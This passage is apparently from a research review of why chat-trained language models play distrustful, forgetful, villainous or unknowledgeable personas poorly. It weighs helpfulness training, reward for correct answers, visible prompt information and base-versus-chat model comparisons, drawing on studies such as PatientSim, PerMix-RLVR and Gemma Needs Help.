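There is also some evidence from a moral questionnaire that models can represent callous people. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 consistently scored low on care and fairness when they played eight toxic personas, so training had not forced them to give caring answers in every role. But choosing a callous answer is much easier than staying callous throughout a conversation.

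### Poor scheming or suppressed deception?

Claude Opus 4.1 turned the contest between Maeve and Erawan, the two scheming fantasy villains, into a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. In the same scene, GLM-4.6 had Maeve probe for weaknesses while Erawan tested what she was offering, and the rater deducted half as many points from its version.

We would not expect a model that avoids hostile text to add insults and threats that the characters don't need. Poor strategic writing explains the added hostility more directly. To write a schemer well, a model has to track what each character knows, choose what to hide, and give the schemer a plausible reason for every line. Anger is easier to write because a single line can show it.

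However, if poor planning were the whole problem, reasoning before answering should have helped, and on average it didn't. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's villain score from 2.71 to 2.82 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 2.69 to 2.55. Still, developers may have trained reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, in which case it might not help much with plotting. The evidence therefore rules out neither poor planning nor suppression.

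To explain the added aggression, Yi and colleagues suggest that safety guardrails may penalise deceptive language more heavily than "generic aggression". Such a model would keep a villain's anger but lose the lies, which is roughly what happened with Maeve and Erawan. This is plausible because developers often train models to be honest as well as harmless, and it would also explain the large drop at egoists.

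Yi and colleagues did not test whether training against harm causes the gap, and poor strategic writing would produce the same pattern. Good characters who have to deceive someone would be a useful comparison. If a model played a heroic spy as badly as a scheming villain, either a blanket penalty on deception or poor strategic writing could be the cause. If it played only the spy well, both explanations would be much weaker, and something about the villain's malice would have to matter.

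The reply also makes the theory less useful for explaining distrustful patients. A distrustful patient can be rude but completely honest, while an overly positive patient has to mislead the doctor. If training suppressed deception more than aggression, overly positive patients should be harder to play, but the models in PatientSim played them far better than distrustful ones.

The cheerful patient's optimism isn't malicious, so there is no reason for training against harm to suppress it. By the same reasoning, suppressed deception would explain why models struggle to play scheming villains, but not why they struggle to play the distrustful patient, who mainly needs to withhold an answer from someone who has asked for it. There is little reason for harmlessness training to discourage that, but a direct reason for helpfulness training to do so.

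## Does training for helpfulness explain the gap?

Helpfulness training is a better explanation than training against harm for why models playing patients tell the doctor too much, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In the best controlled experiment, rewarding a model for correct answers to math problems only slightly reduced how faithfully it played its persona. Models may also play forgetful or ignorant characters badly for other reasons. For example, the facts a character has forgotten are often in the model's context.

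### Why forgetting is a good test

Suppose a model is playing a forgetful patient, and its prompt lists her medicines as warfarin and lisinopril. When a doctor asks what she takes, the model has to answer as though the list weren't there. In almost any other conversation, the best answer to a question about a supplied document uses the document fully and correctly. People who compare answers will usually prefer that kind of answer, and instruction-tuning data will contain many examples of it.

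Forgetful personas test the helpfulness explanation better than distrustful ones do. Either safety or helpfulness training could stop a model from playing a patient who snaps at the doctor, but safety training is unlikely to stop it from playing one who forgets her tablets.

Forgetting also differs from the false cheerfulness that models play well. An overly positive patient misleads the doctor but still has an answer to every question, whereas a forgetful one often has none. Kyung and colleagues similarly point out that forgetful and confused patients often have to withhold a clear answer.

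Models trained to be helpful can still give such answers. In one of their sample conversations, Llama 3.3 70B plays a patient who remembers having high blood pressure and "something with my thyroid", then says that is all. When asked about family illnesses, the patient vaguely recalls that their father had something wrong with his heart. But the forgetful patients Llama 3.3 played said about as much as those with perfect recall, roughly 50 words a turn.

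### What DeepSeek's extra training changed

Two of the eight models that Kyung and colleagues tested in PatientSim allow a rough before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek made one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, by training the other, the chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to imitate the output of the reasoning model R1.

| Persona | Llama 3.3 70B | After DeepSeek's training | Conversations per model |
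|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall | 3.57 | 2.92 | about 51 |
| Highly confused | 4.00 | 2.50 | about 8 |
| Distrustful | 4.00 | 4.00 | about 17 |
| Impatient | 4.00 | 3.41 | about 17 |

The numbers of conversations are estimates that fit the rounding of the published scores.

The extra training made the model much worse at playing forgetful and confused patients but didn't change its distrust score. If one habit, such as never withholding anything, had caused both problems, both scores should have fallen. This suggests that forgetting and distrust have partly separate causes, as did the weak correlation between the two scores across all eight models. Much of R1's output is careful reasoning towards a correct answer, and imitating it could plausibly make a model worse at playing vague or muddled personas without affecting a hostile tone.

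The low-recall result is the best supported of the four, since the average fell by 0.65 over 51 conversations, or about 33 points in total. The confusion result depends on only about eight conversations. The distrust score may also miss a change, because it can't go above 4 and may largely reflect tone. The DeepSeek model's distrustful patients could have become more forthcoming without their score falling. The fall in impatience also complicates the findings, because it means the extra training did affect one of the unpleasant personas.

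The comparison doesn't isolate helpfulness either. DeepSeek's training changed how the model reasons and writes, and it may have changed how well the model follows long instructions. The instructions for the confused persona are unusually long. The patient starts out dazed and recovers in stages as the doctor offers reassurance, and a model that lost track of the stages would score badly however helpful it was. Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which may repeat facts the patient is supposed to have forgotten.

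### What a reward for correct answers does to a persona

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) studied how reinforcement learning on checkable answers affects personas. It first compared two finished models, Qwen3 32B, which had been trained this way, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had not. Both solved math problems while playing a kindergartener, and a DeepSeek model judged whose answers sounded more like a small child's. It preferred Llama's in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33.0%, with the rest tied. The two models also differ in size and maker, so the result only hints that this training makes models worse at playing a persona.

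The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect such an effect. In their simplified model, each answer has a style $s$, such as a child's way of talking. Let $\mu(s,x)$ be the probability that the starting model solves problem $x$ when it uses that style. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the usual penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. Training then multiplies the weight of each correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the weight of each wrong answer alone. Averaging over the correct and wrong answers in a style gives

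$$\pi^*(s\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big].$$

Suppose $\beta=0.2$, so that $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 148. A textbook style that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of about 119, and a childish style that is right 5% of the time gets a weight of about 8.4. If the two styles start out equally likely, the textbook style becomes about 14 times as likely as the childish one. The childish style becomes rarer only because it usually comes with wrong answers, since the reward doesn't penalise childish language itself. A similar reward for answering questions about a patient's record would make forgetfulness rarer in the same way.

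To test the effect under controlled conditions, Oh and colleagues trained several copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same grade-school math problems. They then measured each model's stability, which is its accuracy under its worst persona divided by its accuracy under its best, using 16 personas and a harder set of problems. They also measured persona consistency on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark scored by LLM judges.

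| Training | Stability | Persona consistency | Mean of all five PersonaGym scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.619 | 3.19 | 2.76 |
| Imitating plain solutions | 0.805 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| Imitating solutions rewritten in a persona's voice | 0.591 | 3.31 | 2.77 |
| Reward for correct answers | 0.675 | 3.06 | 2.79 |
| Same reward, with a random persona in each prompt | 0.818 | 3.41 | 2.87 |

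The reward for correct answers made the model steadier across personas but very slightly less faithful to them. Faithfulness fell from 3.19 to 3.06. The PersonaGym scores all fit an average of 32 ratings, as two judges and 16 personas would produce, so the fall is probably four points summed over all the ratings. The mean of the five scores rose slightly. A separate score for speaking as the persona would speak fell more, from 2.44 to 2.13.

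Training a model to imitate plain solutions damaged persona consistency much more than rewarding correct ones did. Consistency rose above its starting level in two cases where the training prompts included personas. One was the researchers' proposed fix, PerMix-RLVR, which uses the same reward for correct answers but puts a randomly chosen character, such as an anxious person or a conspiracy theorist, in the system message for each problem. A reward for accuracy therefore doesn't have to weaken a persona, and it may matter more whether the model practises answering in character.

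But PerMix-RLVR may not help simulate forgetful patients, because the stability score penalizes a persona's ignorance. The 16 test personas include a kindergartener and someone "dumb and lazy", who ought to do badly at math. PerMix-RLVR raised accuracy under the worst persona from 28.6% to 41.0%, which is useful in a math assistant but probably makes the model worse at simulating a struggling pupil.

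The problem shows in the sample answers, where each version of the model played the kindergartener and had to find the distance between two points on a grid. The starting model replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10 and offered to help with something else. The version trained with the plain reward began the same way, then used Pythagoras' theorem anyway. The PerMix-RLVR version said it wasn't good at this kind of math, applied the distance formula, credited a friend with the hardest step and got the right answer.

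Oh and colleagues consider the last answer the best balance between character and correctness. But this child has the same fault as the patient who complains about the doctor's question and then lists every medicine. The prompt did tell the kindergartener to solve problems, so a correct answer was not simply a failure to follow instructions.

### Patients who give too much detail

Simulated patients also overshare facts that they have no reason to forget. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) wanted to test a diagnostic system that asks clarifying questions, but PatientSim's patients often gave enough detail without them. So they told the simulated patients to be vague about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it better or worse.

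The researchers also adjusted the personas after interviewing physicians. Patients with high recall still remembered past illnesses accurately but became less specific about the current one. Talkative patients could cover missing details with long, mostly irrelevant stories.

Three physicians then compared replies from the original and vaguer simulators at the end of 41 conversations, without knowing which was which. They preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and found the two comparable in the rest. Their agreement was barely better than chance (AC1 of 0.06), although it rose to 0.48 for cases where they made a definite judgement. This is modest evidence that the original simulated patients were too precise.

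In a separate review of ten whole conversations, two physicians found the vagueness plausible. They also noticed patients who suddenly revealed a symptom late in the conversation or suggested their own diagnosis. The prompt encouraged some of this self-diagnosis, since patients with advanced English were supposed to do it.

Helpfulness training could explain why the original patients were so precise, but so could their prompt. The prompt included a detailed account of the illness and instructions for patients with high recall to make sure their memories matched the record. Won and colleagues made the patients vaguer by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. Evidently, the trained model could still be prompted to give incomplete answers, just as simulated customers could be prompted to be curt.

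### The forgotten facts are in the prompt

A forgetful patient would be hard for a model to play even without helpfulness training, because PatientSim's prompt contains the facts that the patient should forget. The model has to select which facts the patient has forgotten and keep that selection the same throughout the conversation. It also has to avoid words such as drug names, which are easy for a language model to predict once they have appeared in the prompt.

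Under this explanation, the model fails to ignore information in its prompt, and has no particular tendency to help the doctor. One remedy is to delete the forgotten facts from the prompt, as Jang and colleagues did with clinical facts before the DischargeBench quiz. This would probably work, but it wouldn't show which explanation was right, because even the most helpful model can't reveal a medicine that isn't in its prompt. A better clue is whether the model answers "I don't know" or makes something up when it has no fact to give.

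In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B play patients. Each patient had two of six communication problems, such as poor memory, distress or limited medical vocabulary. Without any checking, the model invented symptoms in 24.2% of its responses.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce this. A check that used only prompting lowered the rate to 17.8%, and their full system lowered it to 6.7%. The full system splits each reply into separate medical claims, looks up related terms in a medical database, and compares the claims with the patient's record. For example, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes if the record contains a suitable drug. "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient has no diabetes, and the model then has to rewrite the reply.

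Visible information can't explain these inventions, since an invented symptom isn't in the record. A habit of always supplying an answer could, but the model may also have taken an instruction to be confused as permission to add things, as in the researchers' example of a muddled patient who mentions a sore leg for no reason. The rates cover all six communication problems, so they don't show how often the instruction to forget was responsible.

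Some invention is also realistic, since Mansouri and colleagues cite research showing that real patients merge separate episodes of illness and remember events that never happened. Their checker makes the simulated patient a fairer test for a medical AI, but it may also remove a real feature of bad memory. Average realism ratings fell slightly, from 4.18 without checking to 4.05 with the full system.

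Even with the checker, the simulated patients made diagnosis much harder. The seven models that played the doctor were 15 to 25 percentage points less accurate than they were with patients who communicated clearly. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen2.5 72B, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%. A chat model can therefore play an uninformative patient, at least when its instructions describe the problem in detail and other software checks its replies.

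### Pupils who know too much

Models have much the same difficulty playing weak pupils, and researchers can compare their answers with those of real children. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that the student might not always be right.

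The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 95.6% and 98.5%. Newer models were no more realistic. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Llama 3.3 70B, which played distrustful patients well, scored 96.6%. Random guessing gave a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

The passage was in the prompt, so the models could look up most of the answers. To limit this, Balog and Bakken had the model first extract a limited number of statements from the passage, then answer using only those statements. This brought several models significantly closer to the real pupils, which fits the visible-information explanation but, as with the patient's record, doesn't rule out helpfulness training.

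The wording of the prompt may also be partly responsible. The models answered one question at a time in the role of a typical pupil. If most pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score far higher than a typical pupil. The same could happen with a forgetful patient. If the patient remembers each medicine more often than not, the most likely answer to each question is the correct one, even though such a patient would probably forget something over a whole conversation.

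A model might do better if the prompt specified how often to make mistakes. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared GPT-4's bugs with students' bugs. GPT-4's mix of bugs was implausible by default but became realistic when the prompt described common errors and how often they usually occur.

Visible information can't be the whole explanation for overly clever pupils, because models also reveal knowledge that they acquired in training. Researchers can't hide this knowledge, such as how to subtract, the way they can hide a reading passage. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that help teachers practise. GPT-4o or GPT-5.3-chat played each pupil from a description of what the child knew and misunderstood.

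Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations in which people had found at least one departure from the pupil's description. Knowledge or methods that the child shouldn't have had accounted for 66.9% of these departures in the subtraction task, 55.4% in a science task and 36.5% in simple addition. Because the sample included only conversations with departures, these figures don't show how often the models made such mistakes.

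The researchers then tested whether some of the failures would recur. GPT-5.3-chat repeated its mistake 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's last question about subtraction, and 70.0% to 90.0% of the time when also given the preceding conversation, depending on how the researchers supplied it. A test of isolated questions would therefore underestimate the problem.

More capable models generally repeated the mistakes less often. This looks like the opposite of Balog and Bakken's result, in which the newest models were the least childlike, but the tasks were very different. GPT-5.3-chat had also already failed every selected case, so the selection favoured the other models.

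More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on isolated questions but slightly worse when it was given the conversation. This fits the suspicion that R1's style of reasoning made DeepSeek's model worse at playing forgetful patients, although neither comparison shows how reasoning would cause the problem.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had already got models to give the wrong answers that a particular misconception would produce. Maintaining the misconception throughout a conversation with a teacher is a harder test. A model playing a forgetful patient faces a similar test when a doctor gently rephrases a question about medication.

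There are two explanations for why a model fails to stay ignorant when its role requires it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot really "unknow" what they have learned, so expert knowledge shapes their answers even when they play a novice. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a related view that attributes the problem to both the reasoning a model acquires in pretraining and its habit of being helpful. If knowledge alone is enough to cause the problem, a base model should have it too, since it has the knowledge but little or no training as an assistant.

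## Would a model without chat training do better?

A base model would probably make a less forthcoming simulated user than a chat model, but it might be no better at playing a distrustful patient on request. Two recent studies compared how base and chat models continue real conversations and respond to criticism, but neither assigned the models a difficult persona. The most direct evidence on distrust comes from two Meta chat models built on the same base model. One was mediocre at playing distrustful patients and the other scored perfectly, so the base model can't account for the difference.

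### The case for blaming pretraining

A base model learns how guarded people talk only from examples of them talking, and there may be few of these. Impatient customers hang up, and suspicious patients answer in one word. People who give long interviews have usually chosen to talk. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) add in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that most dialogue in training data is fairly short or comes from people who reply to each other hours or days apart. The data may therefore contain many angry comments but few conversations in which someone stays suspicious for twenty turns.

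Such a shortage might be hard to fix in post-training, because preference tuning multiplies the odds that the model starts with. Suppose a guarded reply starts out 100 times less likely than a cooperative one, and $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1. The guarded reply then needs a reward 4.6 points higher for the two to become equally likely. Reinforcement learning also rewards only replies that the model produces, so a very rare kind of reply may never be rewarded.

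There is some evidence that difficult characters are rare in fiction. Yi and colleagues drew their Moral RolePlay benchmark from a collection of 54,591 character portrayals, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted by moral level. Only 2.6% of them, about 1,400, were villains.

But the rest of their count doesn't fit the idea that models play some characters badly because those characters are rare. Egoists made up 27.5% of the portrayals, slightly more than the 23.6% for moral paragons, yet models played egoists much worse. Villains were about a tenth as common as egoists, but models played them only slightly worse. Unpleasant scenes were also common in the collection. Gemini labelled 47.3% of the scenes negative in tone and 31.8% positive.

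These shares also come from a filtered set of scenes, which may differ a lot from pretraining text as a whole. Even a tiny share of a modern pretraining corpus is a lot of text. Meta's model page, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, reports about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data. If only one token in 100,000 came from a conversation with a guarded person, that would be 150 million tokens, or roughly a thousand novels.

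### How a base model could revive a rare character

The opposite view is that pretraining teaches a model a wide range of human voices and post-training narrows it. Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of personas. In their account, the probability that a person says $u$ next, given the conversation so far $c$, is

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz.$$

Here $z$ stands for everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, such as mood, beliefs and aims. The formula averages over all the people who might be speaking and gives more weight to those who fit the conversation so far. With enough representative training text, a base model's predictions should approach this average.

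A rare kind of speaker can become likely once the transcript contains evidence of one. Suppose 5% of patients are guarded and the rest are cooperative. When asked about medicines, guarded patients dodge the question 60% of the time and cooperative patients 2% of the time. An ideal base model would have the patient dodge the first question about 5% of the time. After one dodge, the probability that the patient is guarded rises from 5% to 61%, and the probability of another dodge rises to about 38%. After a second dodge, the probability that the patient is guarded rises to 98%.

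A base model might therefore produce cooperative patients by default but still play a guarded one well when given a line or two of suitable dialogue. The shortage of guarded people in pretraining text would matter mainly if it left the model too few examples to learn how they talk.

Kang and colleagues argue that chat training breaks this mechanism. Developers want an assistant with one consistent voice, so the personality part of $z$ comes to depend very little on the conversation. In the example, the model would go on writing a cooperative patient even after the first dodge. Chat training may make it harder for a model to play someone other than the assistant, but it doesn't make it impossible, since three of the chat models in PatientSim got perfect scores for distrust.

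### Base models as simulated users

To test their view, Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their chat or reasoning versions. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and were released by the end of 2025. Each model read part of a real conversation and wrote eight versions of the next message from one of the people in it. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chats with AI systems, and two sets of task-based dialogues between people.

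The researchers first measured how well each model predicted human messages and messages it had written itself. Base models predicted both about equally well, while chat models predicted their own messages very well and human ones much less well.

The researchers also compared collections of messages using MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses kinds of messages people write or produces kinds they don't. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and on both sets of AI chats, while the chat models scored substantially lower. Base models also gave more varied replies to the same Reddit conversation.

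The result closest to the over-cooperative patient comes from a travel-planning task in which one person had a private list of preferences and another helped plan the trip. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each preference the first person mentioned.

| Who wrote the traveller's messages | Preferences marked per message |
|---|---|
| People | 0.9 |
| Base models | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Chat models | 2.8 to 6.6 |

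In one conversation, the helper opened by asking how the traveller was. The human traveller and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the helper. The chat model also said it was fine, but then asked for recommendations that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Like the patient who lists every medicine, it volunteered too much, even though the helper had asked only a simple question.

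The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Kang and colleagues note that chat models tended to repeat the wording of the list, while base models paraphrased it, so Gemini could spot the chat models' preferences more easily. The prompts also differed. The base models continued a transcript, whereas the chat models were told to simulate the user. Some chat models might have disclosed less if told to.

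Base models had little or no advantage on another measure. The researchers labelled each message in a set of booking conversations by its function, such as giving information or making a request. They then compared how often each sequence of three functions appeared in human and simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Base version | Chat or reasoning version |
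|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.331 | 0.389 |

Chat training did not make Qwen2.5 worse on this measure, and for single acts its chat version was clearly closer to people than its base version. But the two Qwen2.5 chat models in PatientSim, which were of different sizes, were the worst of the eight at playing distrustful patients. A model family can therefore keep an ordinary user's pattern of requests and answers after chat training and still fail at playing distrust.

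The study gives good reason to think that chat training makes simulated users more forthcoming by default. Like most research on simulated customers, though, it left the user's temper unspecified, and none of its conversations came with a persona such as "distrustful" or "impatient". It therefore doesn't show how well a base model would play someone difficult on purpose.

Like chat models, base models may also simulate pupils who know too much. Kang and colleagues think that base models struggle to "unknow" what they have learned. They say, without giving measurements, that base models reproduce typical human errors and false beliefs, but usually less often than people do. If they are right, chat training can't be the only reason that simulated pupils know too much, and removing it would only partly solve the problem.

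### Chat training can raise distress as well as lower it

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found in *Gemma Needs Help* that chat training makes some models calmer and more pleasant, but not all. This makes it a less obvious explanation for the trouble with irritable personas. They gave chat models questions and puzzles, many of them impossible, and repeatedly told the models that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the most negative statement in each response and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a breakdown).

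After seven rejections, more than 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B contained a response that scored 5 or more for frustration, which Soligo and colleagues count as high. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

To find out whether this came from pretraining, they needed to compare base models with chat models. A base model isn't trained to answer a user's message, so they used prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of a response and the model continues it. The procedure had several steps:

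1. They took 20 highly frustrated responses by the Gemma chat model, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions.
2. They cut each response at its first emotional words. They also cut the puzzle responses 20 tokens in, while the tone was still neutral.
3. Claude paraphrased the openings, so that Gemma's own style would not favour the Gemma models.
4. The base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.
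5. The judge scored only the new text.

The late cut tests whether a model keeps up a mood that is already there. The early cut tests whether it introduces one.

The three base models expressed similar amounts of distress on the number puzzles, where none had an average score above 1.5. They differed more on the text questions, where 14% of OLMo's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's.

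Chat training then raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral openings, Gemma's base model showed high frustration 2% of the time and its chat model 6% of the time, while the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Models that start out similar can therefore end up with very different temperaments, depending on how their developers train them next. Soligo and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible, and they suggest studying OLMo, whose training reduced distress.

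#### Gemma's distress isn't impatience

These results concern what a model expresses as itself, and the researchers deliberately excluded role-play. In one test, a second model tried to provoke emotions in free conversation and was told not to use role-play to do it. Neither Gemma's frustration nor Qwen's calm therefore shows how well that model would play an irritable patient.

Gemma also aimed its distress mostly at itself. It apologised at length, and words like "struggling" and "myself" were typical of its most frustrated answers. In the free conversations, it showed more fear, depression and frustration than the other models tested, but not more anger. An impatient patient is annoyed with the doctor, so Gemma in distress was closer to the overanxious patient, whom nearly all chat models play well.

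A reader commenting on the shorter online version of *Gemma Needs Help* guessed that Google's models are trained so hard to please that they become distressed when they can't. If that is right, the same training could make a model both more distressed and less hostile.

Gemma's expressed frustration also depended on provocation. It stayed flat when the user replied "Okay" or "Go on" instead of rejecting the answer, even on impossible puzzles. A model playing an impatient persona may need similar provocation, and PatientSim's kind, concise doctor provided little.

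The model's earlier replies also affected its later ones. When those replies were hidden, about 14% of its responses to the puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when they were visible. This fits the idea that a model infers who is speaking from the conversation so far, although the model tested here was a chat model.

#### How 280 comparisons nearly removed it

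Soligo and colleagues then tried to make the Gemma chat model calmer. They built 280 pairs of responses, each with a calm and a more frustrated response to the same number puzzle. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the calm ones. Most of the rejected responses were only moderately frustrated, with about two-thirds scoring 3 out of 10. After one pass through the pairs, the average share of high-frustration responses across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%.

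The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but frustration also decreased on factual questions, requests for opinions and ordinary user prompts. Training the model to imitate 650 calm responses, without any frustrated ones to reject, didn't work. The imitation data also made its answers longer, which may have given it more space to express emotion.

This makes it more plausible that developers could remove irritability by accident. If training on a few hundred comparisons about one subject can nearly eliminate an emotion on others, a slight preference for patient answers in a much larger dataset might have a similar effect. But the emotion that nearly disappeared was the assistant's own, and the researchers didn't ask the calmer Gemma to play a frustrated character. Its score on their test of emotional intelligence didn't fall, but that test measures how well a model understands emotions,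 not how well it acts them out.

Two further findings give conflicting hints about how it would have done. Signs of negative emotion in the model's internal activations also fell, even when it processed highly frustrated text, so the training may have changed more than its choice of words. But when the researchers supplied most of an extremely frustrated response, the calmer model continued it with high frustration 38% of the time, about as often as the base model. It could still write such text once something else had set the tone. A persona prompt also sets a tone, although usually by description rather than example.

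### Two Llama models with the same base

A comparison in PatientSim bears more directly on distrust. Kyung and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, in the same roles, and the successor was better at all three difficult personas.

| Persona | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 2.71 | 4.00 |
| Impatient | 3.29 | 4.00 |
| Low recall | 3.25 | 3.57 |

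If each model played a distrustful patient in 17 conversations, the older one scored 46 of a possible 68 points and the newer one scored all 68. A few lucky conversations can't explain a difference that large.

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the older Llama 3.1 70B Instruct have the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, according to Meta's page for the newer model and NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, the page for a compressed copy of the older one. They therefore share the same pretraining, and whatever made one of them better at distrust happened afterwards. MediaPost's *Meta Launches New, 'Cost-Efficient' AI Model* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, credited the newer model's general improvement to advances in post-training. He named "online preference optimization", which usually means preference tuning on answers that the model writes during training.

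The shared base model reached a perfect score after the right post-training, so pretraining did not leave it unable to play distrustful people. The base-model explanation could still hold in a weaker form, in which the base model favours cooperative patients and the newer model's training overcame that tendency while the older model's did not.

The comparison also counts against blaming helpfulness and safety training in general, because Meta says the newer model's post-training aimed at both. If such training held the older model back, the problem must have been mainly in how it was done.

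Better instruction-following may be what changed. PatientSim's persona prompt is long and full of rules, so a model that follows instructions more closely should stick to it better. Meta reports scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. These scores can be compared with the PatientSim scores for three Llama models.

| Model | IFEval (%) | Distrustful | Impatient | Low recall |
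|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 2.24 | 3.18 | 3.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.5 | 2.71 | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.57 |

Distrust and impatience scores rise with IFEval scores, but not in proportion. The second model scores 7.1 points higher than the first on IFEval but only 0.47 higher on distrust, while the third scores 4.6 points higher than the second on IFEval and 1.29 higher on distrust. Low recall scores don't follow the same order. Three models are too few to settle the matter, and IFEval tests instructions such as keeping to a word limit, which is very different from staying suspicious of a doctor.

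Meta also says it worked on reducing unnecessary refusals and on the tone of refusals. It describes this as a continuation of work on Llama 3, so it's unclear how much changed between the two models. Fewer refusals also seem unlikely to fix a simulated patient who was too friendly.

Comparing models within one family doesn't always separate the effects of pretraining and chat training. The 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 both scored below 2 on distrust. Their shared pretraining data or their chat training could be responsible, since the same company handled both stages. The two Llama models are more informative because only one of the two stages changed.

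### Why base models are hard to test fairly

The next step would be to give a base model the role of a distrustful patient, but PatientSim's prompt would need changing first. A chat model treats the prompt as instructions, while a base model treats it as the beginning of a document and might continue with another rule or a description of a second patient.

To get a difficult patient from a model without chat training, a researcher has to write text that the patient's words would naturally follow, such as a transcript with the speaker's name before each line. Kang and colleagues favour life stories or samples of a particular person's dialogue. They point out that a few traits fit many people, so two runs from the same short description can produce patients whose other details conflict. A longer story narrows the possibilities to something close to one person.

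Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes produce replies that don't belong in the conversation, and that they can lose track of a speaker's aims in long conversations. Their remedy is a tandem model, in which the base model writes several possible replies and a chat model picks one without changing it. On the sequences of three acts in booking conversations, the tandem scored 0.280, closer to people than any of the six models in the table above.

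When a tandem plays a distrustful patient, its weak point would be the chat model that picks the reply. In the Patient-Ψ study, GPT-4 and Llama 3 preferred the forthcoming therapy patient that experts found less realistic. A chat model with the same preference might reject the base model's most convincing evasive replies and pick the politest reply instead.

Prompting can also make the comparison unfair. If both models continue a bare transcript, the chat model has to work in a format it is rarely given. If each gets the format that suits it, as in Kang and colleagues' study, any difference in behaviour may come from the prompt. And if the transcript already contains two suspicious replies, the base model has an example to continue, which is much easier than building a character from a description. The chat model would need the same two replies for the comparison to be fair.

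Prefilling avoids some of this because both models continue the same text. But it only measures whether a model maintains or introduces a mood from a given starting point, which is narrower than role-play. The results also depend on which starting points are chosen. Soligo and colleagues took all of theirs from conversations in which Gemma's chat model had become frustrated, and paraphrasing changes the wording of those conversations but not what happened in them.

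Scoring could also mislead. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which judges compared a GPT model's replies with a real person's and took the model for the human 70% of the time. They argue that a model can achieve this by always giving the reply that seems most typically human, whereas real people vary. By the same logic, a judge might rate a chat model that sounds equally suspicious in every reply above a base model whose patients are suspicious in different ways. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a whole collection of the model's replies with a collection from real people. For distrustful personas, that requires replies from real distrustful patients, which the hospital records behind PatientSim don't provide.

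The label "base model" has become less clear, since the pretraining of models like Olmo 3 already includes some assistant-like text. A base model's training data may also include public conversations from Reddit or AI chat collections, so some of its likeness to the people in them could come from memorization.

Finally, many of the base models researchers would want aren't available. Soligo and colleagues couldn't check whether Gemini's distress has the same origin as Gemma's, because they had no access to Gemini's base models. They also had to use Qwen2.5 for the comparison, since the base version of Qwen3 32B wasn't public. By contrast, all six of PatientSim's open models descend from public base models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

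## Why do negative personas fade during a conversation, and what keeps them in place?

As a conversation goes on, a model's replies become more like those it would give with no persona, especially if the other speaker keeps asking for practical help. It isn't clear that unpleasant personas fade faster than pleasant ones. Several methods help a model play difficult characters better without retraining, which suggests that it already had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

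### How quickly personas fade

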